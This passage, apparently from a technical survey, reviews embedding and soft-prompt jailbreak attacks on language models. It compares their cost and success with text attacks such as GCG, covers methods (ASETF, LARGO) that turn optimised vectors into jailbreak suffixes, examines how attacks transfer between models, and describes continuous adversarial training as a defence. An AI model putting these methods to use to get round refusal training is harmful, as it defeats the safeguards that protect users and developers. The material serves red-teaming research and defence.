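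The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one H100 processor. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds. Prefilling, which writes the start of the model's answer for it, and direct prompting, which sends the harmful request unaltered, each took about one second.

Beyer and colleagues report that correlations with the full set reached 0.87 (linear) and 0.94 (rank). The 0.94 is for direct prompting compared across model families, where the other two measures reached 0.79 and 0.90. The 0.87 is unlikely to be for direct prompting across families, because those results did not fall near a straight line. Direct prompting usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full set broke almost every time.

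Direct prompting uses no search or adversarial input, so its strong correlation with the text attacks cannot come from a shared adversarial weakness. The most likely explanation is that some models refuse harmful requests more firmly than others. Firmer refusal would lower the success rate of every method, so the models would rank in much the same order even under two attacks that exploited entirely different flaws. The correlation between embedding attacks and text attacks is therefore weak evidence that they find the same flaws.

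A partial correlation would show how much an embedding attack predicts beyond what direct prompting already does. Write r for its correlation with the full set of text attacks, s for that of direct prompting with the full set, and q for the correlation between the two cheap measures:

partial correlation = (r − s·q) / √((1 − s²)(1 − q²))

With s = 0.94 and r = 0.90, the better of the other two results, the partial correlation would be only 0.07 if q were 0.95, and the second measure would add almost nothing. If q were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.56. The published correlations with the full set are compatible with either value of q. A more direct test would compare individual requests within one model, to see whether embedding attacks and text attacks succeed on the same ones. Even then, shared successes could reflect the fact that some requests are easier than others. Li and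 colleagues attributed about half of the variation in their HarmBench results to the request rather than the model.

Embedding attacks have a practical advantage when there are few test requests. When prompted directly, a firmly trained model may refuse all of them, making it indistinguishable from a slightly weaker one. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked the models better with fewer than 50 requests, while direct prompting did better with more. Both rankings cover models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and these six text attacks. A new attack that exploited a different weakness could change the order.

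## How much control a token gives compared with a vector

An embedding vector gives an attacker far more choices than a token does. Fort measured how much more control over the output the extra choices give, as part of a test of why adversarial examples exist.

### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

Fort hypothesizes that image classifiers are vulnerable because they have many inputs and few possible answers. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, but choosing one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with a single answer. If the space has many more dimensions than there are answers, regions for all the other answers tend to lie close to any given input, so a small change to the input can reach any of them. If the answers far outnumber the dimensions, most regions cannot be neighbours, and the attacker's target is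 probably far away.

Researchers cannot easily test this on image classifiers, which have few classes. With a language model, they can vary both sides. The attacker controls the embeddings at *a* positions and tries to dictate the next *t* tokens. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵗ continuations, or about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 tokens. The hypothesis predicts that the longest continuation an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of positions:

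t_max = κa

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can determine by changing one vector. This control should shrink if the attacker can change only a fraction f of each vector's numbers, or if one perturbation has to work in n contexts at once, each with its own target. The law then becomes t_max = κfa/n.

Fort also defined attack resistance, χ, as the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one bit of output. A vector of d numbers with p bits each holds dp bits, and each output token takes log₂ V bits to specify, so

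χ = dp / (κ · log₂ V)

A lower χ means that the same input gives more control. For random targets, χ cannot be much below 1, because a model that always picks the most likely token cannot produce more distinct outputs than it has distinct inputs.

### Measuring control over random text

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The context and the target were both random tokens, so the target was not a natural continuation. The attack added a perturbation of any size to the embeddings and optimised it for up to 300 gradient steps. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

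| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

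The proportional law held well within a single model. On Pythia-1.4B, the results for 12 combinations of a, f and n fell close to a single line. Attacks could also control tokens far away in the text. On Pythia-70M, inserting up to 100 random tokens between the attack and its target made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still determined about eight tokens.

The pattern is looser across models. Vector size grows fivefold within the Pythia family while χ stays between 15 and 25, which fits the hypothesis. But Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same vector size and nearly the same vocabulary, yet their multipliers are 128, 43 and 78. Phi-1 needs three times as many input bits per output bit as Pythia-1.4B. Something other than vector size, presumably training, must account for the difference.

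### Bits in a token and bits in a vector

Fort attacked tokens only on Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model. At each attack position in turn, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most likely. It did not revisit earlier positions. On average, forcing one target token required replacing 11.7 tokens, forcing two required 16.7 and forcing four required 33.4.

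Fort averaged these results to about 8 replaced tokens per output token. The average gives the most weight to the least precise estimate, and the usual weighting would give about 11. With Fort's figure, the comparison is as follows:

| | One token | One vector | Token as a share of vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls | 15.6 | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | 0.002 |
| Output tokens fixed | 0.12 | 24.2 | 0.005 |
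| Attack resistance (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 | |

If control depended only on the number of bits, each bit would give the same amount of control in a token as in a vector. A vector has about 525 times as many bits as a token but gave only about 200 times as much control, so each bit of a token was 2.6 times as effective. Fort regards this as a close match for such a simple theory, and suggests that tokens give more control per bit because the model was trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors.

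Tokenisation removes 99.8% of the bits an attacker would have at each position, and Fort calls it a very powerful defence in that sense. But the model is no less sensitive to the bits that remain, so an attacker can regain the lost control by writing a longer prompt. At 0.12 output tokens per input token, about 200 input tokens (a few paragraphs of text) would match one vector. This estimate assumes that the proportional law holds for tokens well beyond the four-token targets that Fort tested.

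### How firm the numbers are

The per-bit advantage of tokens depends on counting all 16 bits of every number in a vector, but a model may ignore small differences between numbers. If Pythia-70M effectively used only about 6 of the 16 bits, a vector would hold about 3,100 usable bits and both attacks would have a χ of 8.3. Fort saw signs that the model does not use the full precision. The 200-fold difference in control doesn't depend on how many bits are counted.

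The number of tokens an attack needs depends on how well it searches. A single greedy pass is a weak search, so the true number is probably lower. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) used GCG for prompts of four or more tokens, on models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. A prompt of at most ten tokens made the models produce the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage in over 97% of cases. Those targets were easier than random ones because they fitted the text. The copying shortcut in the *Claudini* benchmark is a more direct comparison. It took 15 tokens to make the model output ten random tokens, or 1.5 tokens per output token. That model was much larger, but the result suggests that Fort's χ of 8.3 for tokens partly reflects the search.

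Vectors can also hold more than Fort found. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a vector placed before a text until the model could reproduce the text from it. For sequences of random words, one vector let Pythia-160M predict 61 more tokens correctly than it could without the vector, and Pythia-1.4B 144 more. Fort's figures were 36 and 128. The measures differ because Kuratov and colleagues counted correct tokens one at a time, with the true preceding text supplied. They also drew whole words from a dictionary, which slightly inflates the count because later fragments of a word are easier to predict.

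The same measure gave 295 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model whose vectors are the same size as Pythia-1.4B's. The theoretical maximum is 1,931, so χ is about 6.5, compared with about 14.5 for Pythia-1.4B on the same basis. χ therefore varies between language models, and the range of 15 to 25 that Fort found for Pythia does not hold for all of them. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pretraining lets a model make fuller use of its input vectors. If so, an attacker would have more control per bit over newer models.

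The proportional law held fairly well in this later work. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly filled its context window. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens of ordinary prose from 16 vectors, somewhat fewer than the 8,192 that strict proportionality would give.

Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity depends on how surprising the text is, not on its length, because the vector only has to supply what the model could not have predicted. One vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens from a novel but only 792 tokens of random words. The total reduction in the model's uncertainty was nearly the same in both cases.

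This helps explain why text attacks do better than Fort's rate suggests. If each suffix token controls 0.12 output tokens, a 20-token suffix would fix two or three random tokens, yet GCG made Vicuna output 88% of a set of exact strings that averaged 16 tokens. Fort used a weaker search and a smaller model, but GCG's target strings were also readable text, which takes fewer bits to specify than random tokens. An attacker who will accept any of many harmful answers needs to specify even fewer bits.

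None of these experiments tests the hypothesis's claim about distance. Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation and left size limits for future work. The results therefore show how much an attacker can control with a given number of bits, but not how small a perturbation can cause a failure. A proportional law would also appear if each vector stored a fixed amount of information, whatever the shape of the regions.

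### What a soft prompt can express that text cannot

Fort compared how much control attackers achieved. Other researchers have studied how much they could achieve with a perfect search. If only the first token varies, a deterministic model can produce at most V different outputs. A vector has no such limit in principle, but a trained model might not respond to the extra detail.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a transformer can be built to produce any of the Vᴺ possible sequences of N tokens from a single vector, where V is the vocabulary size. The vector contains one number for each output token. With a vocabulary of ten and three output tokens, the vector (0.3, 0, 0.7) produces tokens 4, 1 and 8, since 0 stands for token 1, 0.1 for token 2, and so on. One vector can therefore select any of 1,000 outputs, while one token can select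 at most ten. The constructed model needs one number per output token, whereas Fort's trained models needed between 15 and 48.

Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences. The second number is a lower bound because they did not search exhaustively.

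In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved a broader result: for almost every setting of its weights, a GPT-style transformer can produce any sequence of final-layer vectors from some sequence of input vectors. They demonstrated this by making GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training. The theorem allows one free input vector for every output position, so it doesn't show how many tokens a single vector controls. It also gives no method for finding the input, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that it does not carry over to token prompts.

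When a soft prompt outperforms a hard one, the cause may be that text cannot express the same thing or that the search missed the right text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ruled out the second cause by trying every possible text on small models. They trained networks to predict flips of coins with unknown bias, then looked for a six-position prefix that would make a network predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible. None of the 64 possible hard prefixes was optimal, but a soft prefix of six vectors was.

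An ideal predictor that starts with no preference between biases puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/8 after seeing h heads in six flips. One head gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, so no sequence of six flips gives exactly 0.2. The predictor would also remain unsure after so few flips and keep adjusting its estimate. A soft prefix, however, can push the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips can produce.

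Mixtures of the two symbols, the kind of relaxation that PGD on tokens uses, did not reach the optimum either. This gap may be unusually wide because the networks had a vocabulary of two and embeddings of 128 numbers. Large language models usually have more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in each embedding.

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, compared soft and hard prompts on ordinary language models. They specified a next-token probability for every token in the vocabulary and searched for a prompt that would reproduce that distribution. On Llama-3.2-1B, soft prompts of five vectors generally came closer than hard prompts of five tokens, and replacing more of the tokens with vectors improved the match. Their hard-prompt search picked each token using the gradient's linear estimate, which is unreliable, so some of the difference probably comes from the search.

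### What soft prompts cannot do

Wang and colleagues' soft prompts also failed on some of these targets. They could match distributions that were nearly certain or nearly even, but not random ones in between. Five vectors contain 10,240 numbers, while each target specified about 128,000 probabilities. The model also computes its prediction from a final vector of 2,048 numbers, which restricts the distributions it can produce from any input. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training is not the cause.

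In the coin experiments, no prefix, even one of 25 vectors, made the networks predict optimally when the coin was equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, but changing the weights did. Genewein and colleagues explain that a prefix acts as evidence, and more evidence usually narrows a prediction to one possibility instead of keeping both open.

Petrov and colleagues found a limit on how a prefix can change attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position draws on the others. For given inputs to an attention layer, a prefix can only scale down the attention to the content and add a bias in a fixed set of directions. If a position divides its attention among three words in the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, but their proportions stay the same. The researchers trained a small transformer to sort numbers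 in ascending order. No prefix they tuned made it sort in descending order, although retraining the weights did.

This limit probably gives little protection against jailbreaks, because they usually elicit abilities a model already has. The argument also does not cover soft prompts placed after the user's text, where many embedding attacks put them. Vectors in that position can attend to the request, so their effect can depend on its content.

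Even when no text can match a successful soft prompt exactly, some text may still produce the same answer. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) examined steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations and requires access to the model. They proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the resulting internal state. Prompts of limited length can reach only a finite number of points in a continuous space, and steering almost always leads to a point outside that set. The theorem doesn't account for rounding in real hardware. It also applies only to exact states, and a model can give the same answer from many different states.

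## Whether soft prompts carry over to text and to other models

An attacker who can only enter text needs a text prompt that makes the model fail, and a working soft prompt is an obvious starting point for finding one. An attacker without the target's weights must also optimise on a different model and hope that the result works on the target.

### Replacing each vector with the nearest token

The simplest way to convert a soft prompt to text is nearest-token projection. For each vector v, the attacker searches the embedding table for the closest token:

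i* = argminᵢ ‖v − Wᵢ‖

Some researchers use the angle between the vectors or their dot product instead of the distance, and the choice can change the result. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the table contains the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 1). Distance and angle both select the first token, whose embedding equals v. The dot product selects the second token, with a value of 3 rather than 1, because its embedding is longer.

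Projecting each vector onto its nearest token divides the embedding space into cells, one for each token. A cell contains every point closer to its token than to any other, so infinitely many vectors project onto the same token. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examined how differently vectors that project onto the same text can behave.

Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 perform five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. As well as the usual loss, they minimised the squared distance between the soft prompt and the embeddings of a text chosen in advance. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large text collection. They compared these soft prompts with unrestricted ones of the same length.

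| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, close to unrelated text | Word overlap of projected and chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt classified news topics with 89.2% accuracy but projected onto an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified film reviews and projected onto a line of computer code. Soft prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy whether they were close to an accurate description of their task or to unrelated text.

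The effect was weaker for very short prompts, with the overlap with the chosen text falling below 60% at four tokens. The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the restriction lowered accuracy by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues searched for these soft prompts deliberately, so the results don't show how often an ordinary soft prompt projects onto misleading text. But they show that the projected text is poor evidence of what the soft prompt does. The same is true in an adversarial setting, where the altered harmful requests of Li, Fung and colleagues projected back onto the original text.

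### A vector that no projection could save

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* describes a failed attempt to convert a soft prompt into text. The attack places one optimised vector before a maths question to stop a reasoning model from finishing. The vector makes words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each sentence of reasoning. On 50 questions, R1-Llama, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector and 2% of the time without it. Replacing the vector with its nearest token typically returned the loss to its level before optimisation.

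The study then added random noise during training, which should favour vectors that still work after being displaced. Training converged even with noise of 0.2 per coordinate, about ten times the spread of the model's token embeddings, but the projected token still failed, possibly because the optimiser can reduce the noise's effect by lengthening the vector, which also moves it further from the tokens.

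Projecting every 300 steps and continuing from the resulting token didn't work either. The loss jumped after each projection, and the jumps did not shrink over time. Using other measures of closeness also failed. The study instead overwrote one token's entry in the embedding table with the adversarial vector. Its 100% success rates on four models were measured after this change, so they are not evidence that any text causes the failure in the original models.

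*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a single adversarial vector was relatively far from all token embeddings even when the attack kept the vector's length close to that of an average embedding. Excessive length is therefore not the only obstacle to turning soft prompts into text.

The nearest token may also be the wrong choice, because a token can be close in the embedding table without having a similar effect on the model. To recover a user's prompt from a model's internal activations, the method in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) considers several near tokens and uses the recorded activations to choose between them. An attacker could similarly choose between near tokens by their adversarial loss. But in prompt recovery the activations came from real text, so a matching prompt certainly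 exists, whereas an adversarial vector may have no suitable token nearby. PEZ avoids a final conversion by rounding before every model call, but Cakar and colleagues found that it performed poorly for jailbreaks.

### Using a language model to write the text

Two later methods have a language model write text from the whole sequence of vectors. In *ASETF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to do this using pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia. They gave it the first sentence as ordinary text and the second as embeddings from the model they planned to attack, and it learned to write out the second sentence. Adding random noise to the embeddings taught it to handle vectors that match no token exactly.

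One attack on a chat model optimised about 20 vectors to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative answer. A penalty kept the vectors distributed like real token embeddings. GPT-J, given the harmful request as context, then translated the vectors into a text suffix.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the translated suffixes succeeded on 74% of requests on Llama-2 and 82% on Vicuna, compared with 13% and 22% for suffixes made of random tokens. Without the penalty that keeps the vectors similar to token embeddings, the translated suffixes' success rates fell to 57% and 65%, so the penalty appears to help the conversion.

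It is less clear how much of the success came from the vectors. The translator was given the request and often produced a suffix on the same subject. Wang and colleagues describe one suffix that made a request look like part of a discussion instead of a direct demand. A person could write such a suffix without optimising any vectors. When ChatGPT reworded the prompts, the success rate on Llama-2 fell from 74% to 37%. This is still well above the rate for random tokens, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the text's meaning. Random tokens are therefore a weak control, and text translated from random vectors would be a better one because it would be equally fluent.

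*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) uses this better control and has the attacked model convert the optimised vectors into text. The attack optimises 200 vectors placed after the request, then gives them to the model as a message to summarise. The summary becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, the next round starts from the summary's embeddings. The attack stops at the first success or after 15 rounds.

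| Model | Text from optimised vectors | Text from random vectors | Estimate for 15 random texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42% | 2% | 26% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Phi-3, 4 billion parameters | 79% | 5.5% | 57% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured. LARGO could test up to 15 texts per request, but Li, Wang and Mao do not describe giving the random control more than one attempt. If a single random text succeeds with probability p and all attempts are independent, at least one of 15 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. This estimate is probably too high, because some requests are easier than others and repeated attempts would often succeed on the same ones. Optimising the vectors still seems to help, but much of LARGO's apparent advantage over random vectors could come from repeated attempts.

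These success rates come from a test that checks for keywords from the request and no refusal phrases. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the rate on Llama-2-7B from 42% to 28%. By the keyword test, success on the same model also rose with the length of the text, from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300.

LARGO has no published success rate for its vectors before conversion to text. Li, Fung and colleagues found that appended vectors succeeded on 49% of requests on Llama-2 under a strict standard. Conversion may therefore have reduced LARGO's success, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the two studies used different judges and different numbers of vectors.

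### What a failed conversion shows

Projection tests only one text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ other texts as long as a 20-vector soft prompt, so a failed projection is only weak evidence that none of them would work.

The deadlock attack uses a single vector, so brute force could give a much clearer answer. R1-Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, few enough to try each one in the vector's place. If none worked, no one-token prompt would cause the failure in the tested setting, though a longer prompt still might. Fort estimated that matching the control of one vector takes about 200 tokens in a much smaller model, so replacing one vector with one token should usually lose much of that control.

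The experiments on altered requests show that working text can exist even when projection doesn't find it. Li, Fung and colleagues also ran GCG on the same requests, with the same two judges, and it found working suffixes for 8% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model. GCG could add tokens, whereas projection could only replace each vector with one token.

A successful conversion proves that a hard prompt exists, but not that the text exploits the same weakness as the vectors. The text may instead work by putting the request in a different context, as some of the translated suffixes seem to do.

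### Two networks that compute the same function

Text has an advantage over soft prompts when the attacker does not have the target's weights. Every chat model accepts the same sentence, but a vector only fits models whose embeddings have as many coordinates as it has. Even then, the same coordinates can represent different things in different models.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed the general hypothesis that attacks on a shared input, such as text, can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

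They proved this for a simplified network that represents an input x by H numbers, φ(x), and computes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses a rotated representation, with weights that compensate for the rotation Q:

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w′ = Qᵀw

The rotation cancels out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both.

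Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a δ of fixed length, the strongest attack on the first network points in the direction of w. The share of its effect that carries over is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If the angle is 60°, half of the effect carries over. At 90° none does, and at 180° the effect is reversed.

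For a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is approximately

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that |R| reaches 10% is less than one in 300 million.

The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, so any input attack transfers perfectly between them. Real models may agree on ordinary text but respond differently to an adversarial suffix. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models also need not differ by a random rotation.

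The second network is no more robust than the first. An attacker who knew the rotation could add Q⁻¹δ instead of δ and get the full effect, because w · (QQ⁻¹δ) = w · δ. The original attack fails only because the attacker has not converted δ to the second network's coordinates.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

To test the hypothesis on image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights and reaching about 95% accuracy. The researchers optimised a single perturbation to make networks assign 20 images of one class to a particular wrong class. They applied it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers, then tested it on networks they had not used in the optimisation.

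The pixel attacks worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. The attacks on activations mostly failed to transfer, although some at the first layer had partial success. Optimising against up to seven networks at once made no clear difference. Larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the original networks but didn't improve transfer.

The pixel results may make transfer look easier than it is under the usual limits on perturbation size. Gupta and colleagues used limits of 0.25 to 1.0 on the change to each pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest of these is about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest is no restriction. Perturbations that large could add visible features of the target class, which any accurate classifier should recognise.

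For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 vectors placed before harmful requests and tried the vectors on other models of the same width. The eight models formed three groups, with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. The researchers ran each attack five times and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how helpful and harmful the answers were. The vectors had little or no effect on most of the other models. However, the attacks were also unstable on the models they were optimised for, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

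The soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts optimised on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the version they came from.

The researchers compared the models' activations using two measures. Average cosine similarity compares activations directly, so a rotation can reduce it to zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another, which rotation doesn't affect. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity and above 0.99 on CKA. Independently developed models scored below 0.05 on cosine similarity, but their CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99.

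The independent models with a high CKA resemble the two networks in the proof, with similar arrangements in different coordinates, although a high CKA can also arise because a single direction dominates both models' activations. If the resemblance is real, an attacker might convert vectors from one model to another, perhaps by comparing the embeddings of tokens in both vocabularies. Gupta and colleagues inserted the vectors unchanged, so their results do not rule this out.

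### Why some image attacks fail to transfer

Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, but they have transferred less well than researchers expected between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against as many as eight models at once and found little or no transfer to any other model, as Gupta and colleagues recount. Rando and colleagues (2024) also found poor transfer between Chameleon models, which convert images to tokens.

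In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, a vision encoder extracts features from the image, and a projector converts them into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. Gupta and colleagues argue that an adversarial image therefore acts like a soft prompt and fails to transfer for the same reason as soft prompts do.

For comparison, they attacked models from the same family, Prismatic, through text. They used GCG to optimise a suffix against two models and 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 14 other models without an image. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0 to 100% across those 14 models. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

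The proof does not imply this contrast. Pixels are a shared input, like text, so an attack on them should also transfer between models that compute the same function. The failure of image attacks to transfer can be explained only if the models respond differently to adversarial images, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements support this for the Prismatic models. After the projector, no two models represented the same pictures similarly. By the final layer of the language model, models built on the same language model had very similar representations. The researchers also bypassed the encoder and projector by optimising the projected vectors directly against the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector was the main obstacle to transfer. An attacker who can only upload a picture cannot bypass the projector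 this way.

Other image attacks have transferred, including to models whose weights the attackers could not access. Hu and colleagues (2025), for example, describe such attacks in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which the successful attacks differ from the ones that failed:

- Some change the visible meaning of the image, for instance by including written instructions.
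- Some aim for toxic output in general instead of making the model follow harmful instructions.
- Others, including those of Hu and colleagues, pursue a specific target instead of using one image to make a model comply with any harmful request.

Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference matters most. But the simplest version of their explanation is ruled out. Image attacks can't fail to transfer just because images reach the language model as vectors, since the images in the attacks that do transfer reach it as vectors too.

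The attacker's goal probably also matters. Written words in a picture can work on any model that can read them. A perturbation that makes one encoder detect the wrong object may also affect another encoder with similar visual features. A universal jailbreak image, by contrast, must control the language model's responses to many requests, and the projectors in different models may turn the same image into very different vectors. Testing this explanation would require changing the goal while keeping the models and optimisation method the same.

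### When text attacks transfer

Adversarial text has transferred to closed models since the first GCG experiments. Gupta and colleagues report that a suffix Zou and colleagues optimised on Vicuna succeeded around 24% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. This is a much higher rate than soft prompts achieved between unrelated models.

Converting a soft prompt to text lets an attacker use it on models that could not accept the original vectors. Llama-2-7B has an embedding width of 4,096 and Llama-2-13B has one of 5,120, so neither can use the other's soft prompts. Li, Wang and Mao tested LARGO suffixes that had worked on one model against other models. The suffixes succeeded in 8% to 31% of cases, compared with 1% to 13% for GCG. The highest rate was for suffixes transferred from Llama-2-13B to Llama-2-7B.

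The ASETF suffixes transferred more often. Wang and colleagues optimised them on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, and the suffixes succeeded on 59% of requests on Vicuna-13B, 32% on Llama-2-13B and 39% on ChatGLM3-6B. The corresponding rates for GCG were 36%, 17% and 28%. In both studies, the readable text may have transferred better because it worked partly through its meaning, which different models are likely to interpret similarly.

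The success of unreadable suffixes needs another explanation. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models. They then examined when a suffix also worked on other requests or other models.

One of their measures uses the refusal direction, v, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation after adding a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

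push = a · v − a′ · v

Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction transferred more often. Requests that produced less activation along that direction without a suffix were easier to break. Similarity between the original request and the new one mattered much less, explaining at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix worked on a new request within the same model. A large push may partly result from the model's readiness to comply rather than cause it. But Ball and colleagues improved the attack's success rate by modifying it based on their findings.

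Suffixes optimised on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen-2.5-3B more often than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama. Similarity between the two models' representations cannot explain this difference on its own, because it is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. A more likely cause is that Qwen was easier to break. Of the four models, Qwen was also the one on which suffixes most often worked for requests they were not optimised for.

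Text attacks also transfer better between related models. In *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GCG prompts optimised on a publicly released model worked better on that model's five fine-tuned variants than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. Soft prompts also transferred better between related models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, so the similarity of models' representations still matters even when the models share an input. Tan and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use the released model's internal activations to predict which successful prompts would also work on its fine-tuned variants, without access to the variants' weights or activations.

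## Training on embedding attacks to resist text attacks

Nobody can type a soft prompt, but developers may still find it useful for adversarial training. This training needs a new attack for every example, and GCG is far too slow for that, whereas an embedding attack can succeed within about ten steps. If training against embedding attacks also protected against text attacks, developers could make models robust with a small fraction of the compute.

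### Why it might work

Replacing token j with token i adds Wᵢ − Wⱼ to the embedding at that position, where Wᵢ is the embedding of token i. If training keeps a model safe whenever each embedding in a request moves by at most ε, the model also stays safe under any token swaps that keep each embedding within ε of the original.

The radii that developers use are too small for this argument. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used radii of 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length on models with 7 billion parameters. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 19 to 28 times the radius. GCG also adds tokens to the request, while the training attack only changes the embeddings of tokens already there.

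Any protection against text attacks must therefore come from generalisation. An adversarial suffix and a small embedding change might affect the model's internal state in similar ways, so that a model trained to resist one also resists the other, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### The training objective

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The attacker picks the perturbation δ that maximises the loss, and the developer picks the weights θ that minimise the result:

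min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, adapts this to chat models. Let e(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request, ŷ a harmful answer and y a refusal. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = argmax log p(ŷ | e(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Leaving out the weights on each term, the developer then minimises

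−log p(y | e(x) + δ*) + log p(ŷ | e(x) + δ*) − log p(y′ | x′)

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary question and its answer. The term with y rewards refusing under attack, and the term with ŷ penalises the harmful answer. The term with y′ preserves usefulness. Without it, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

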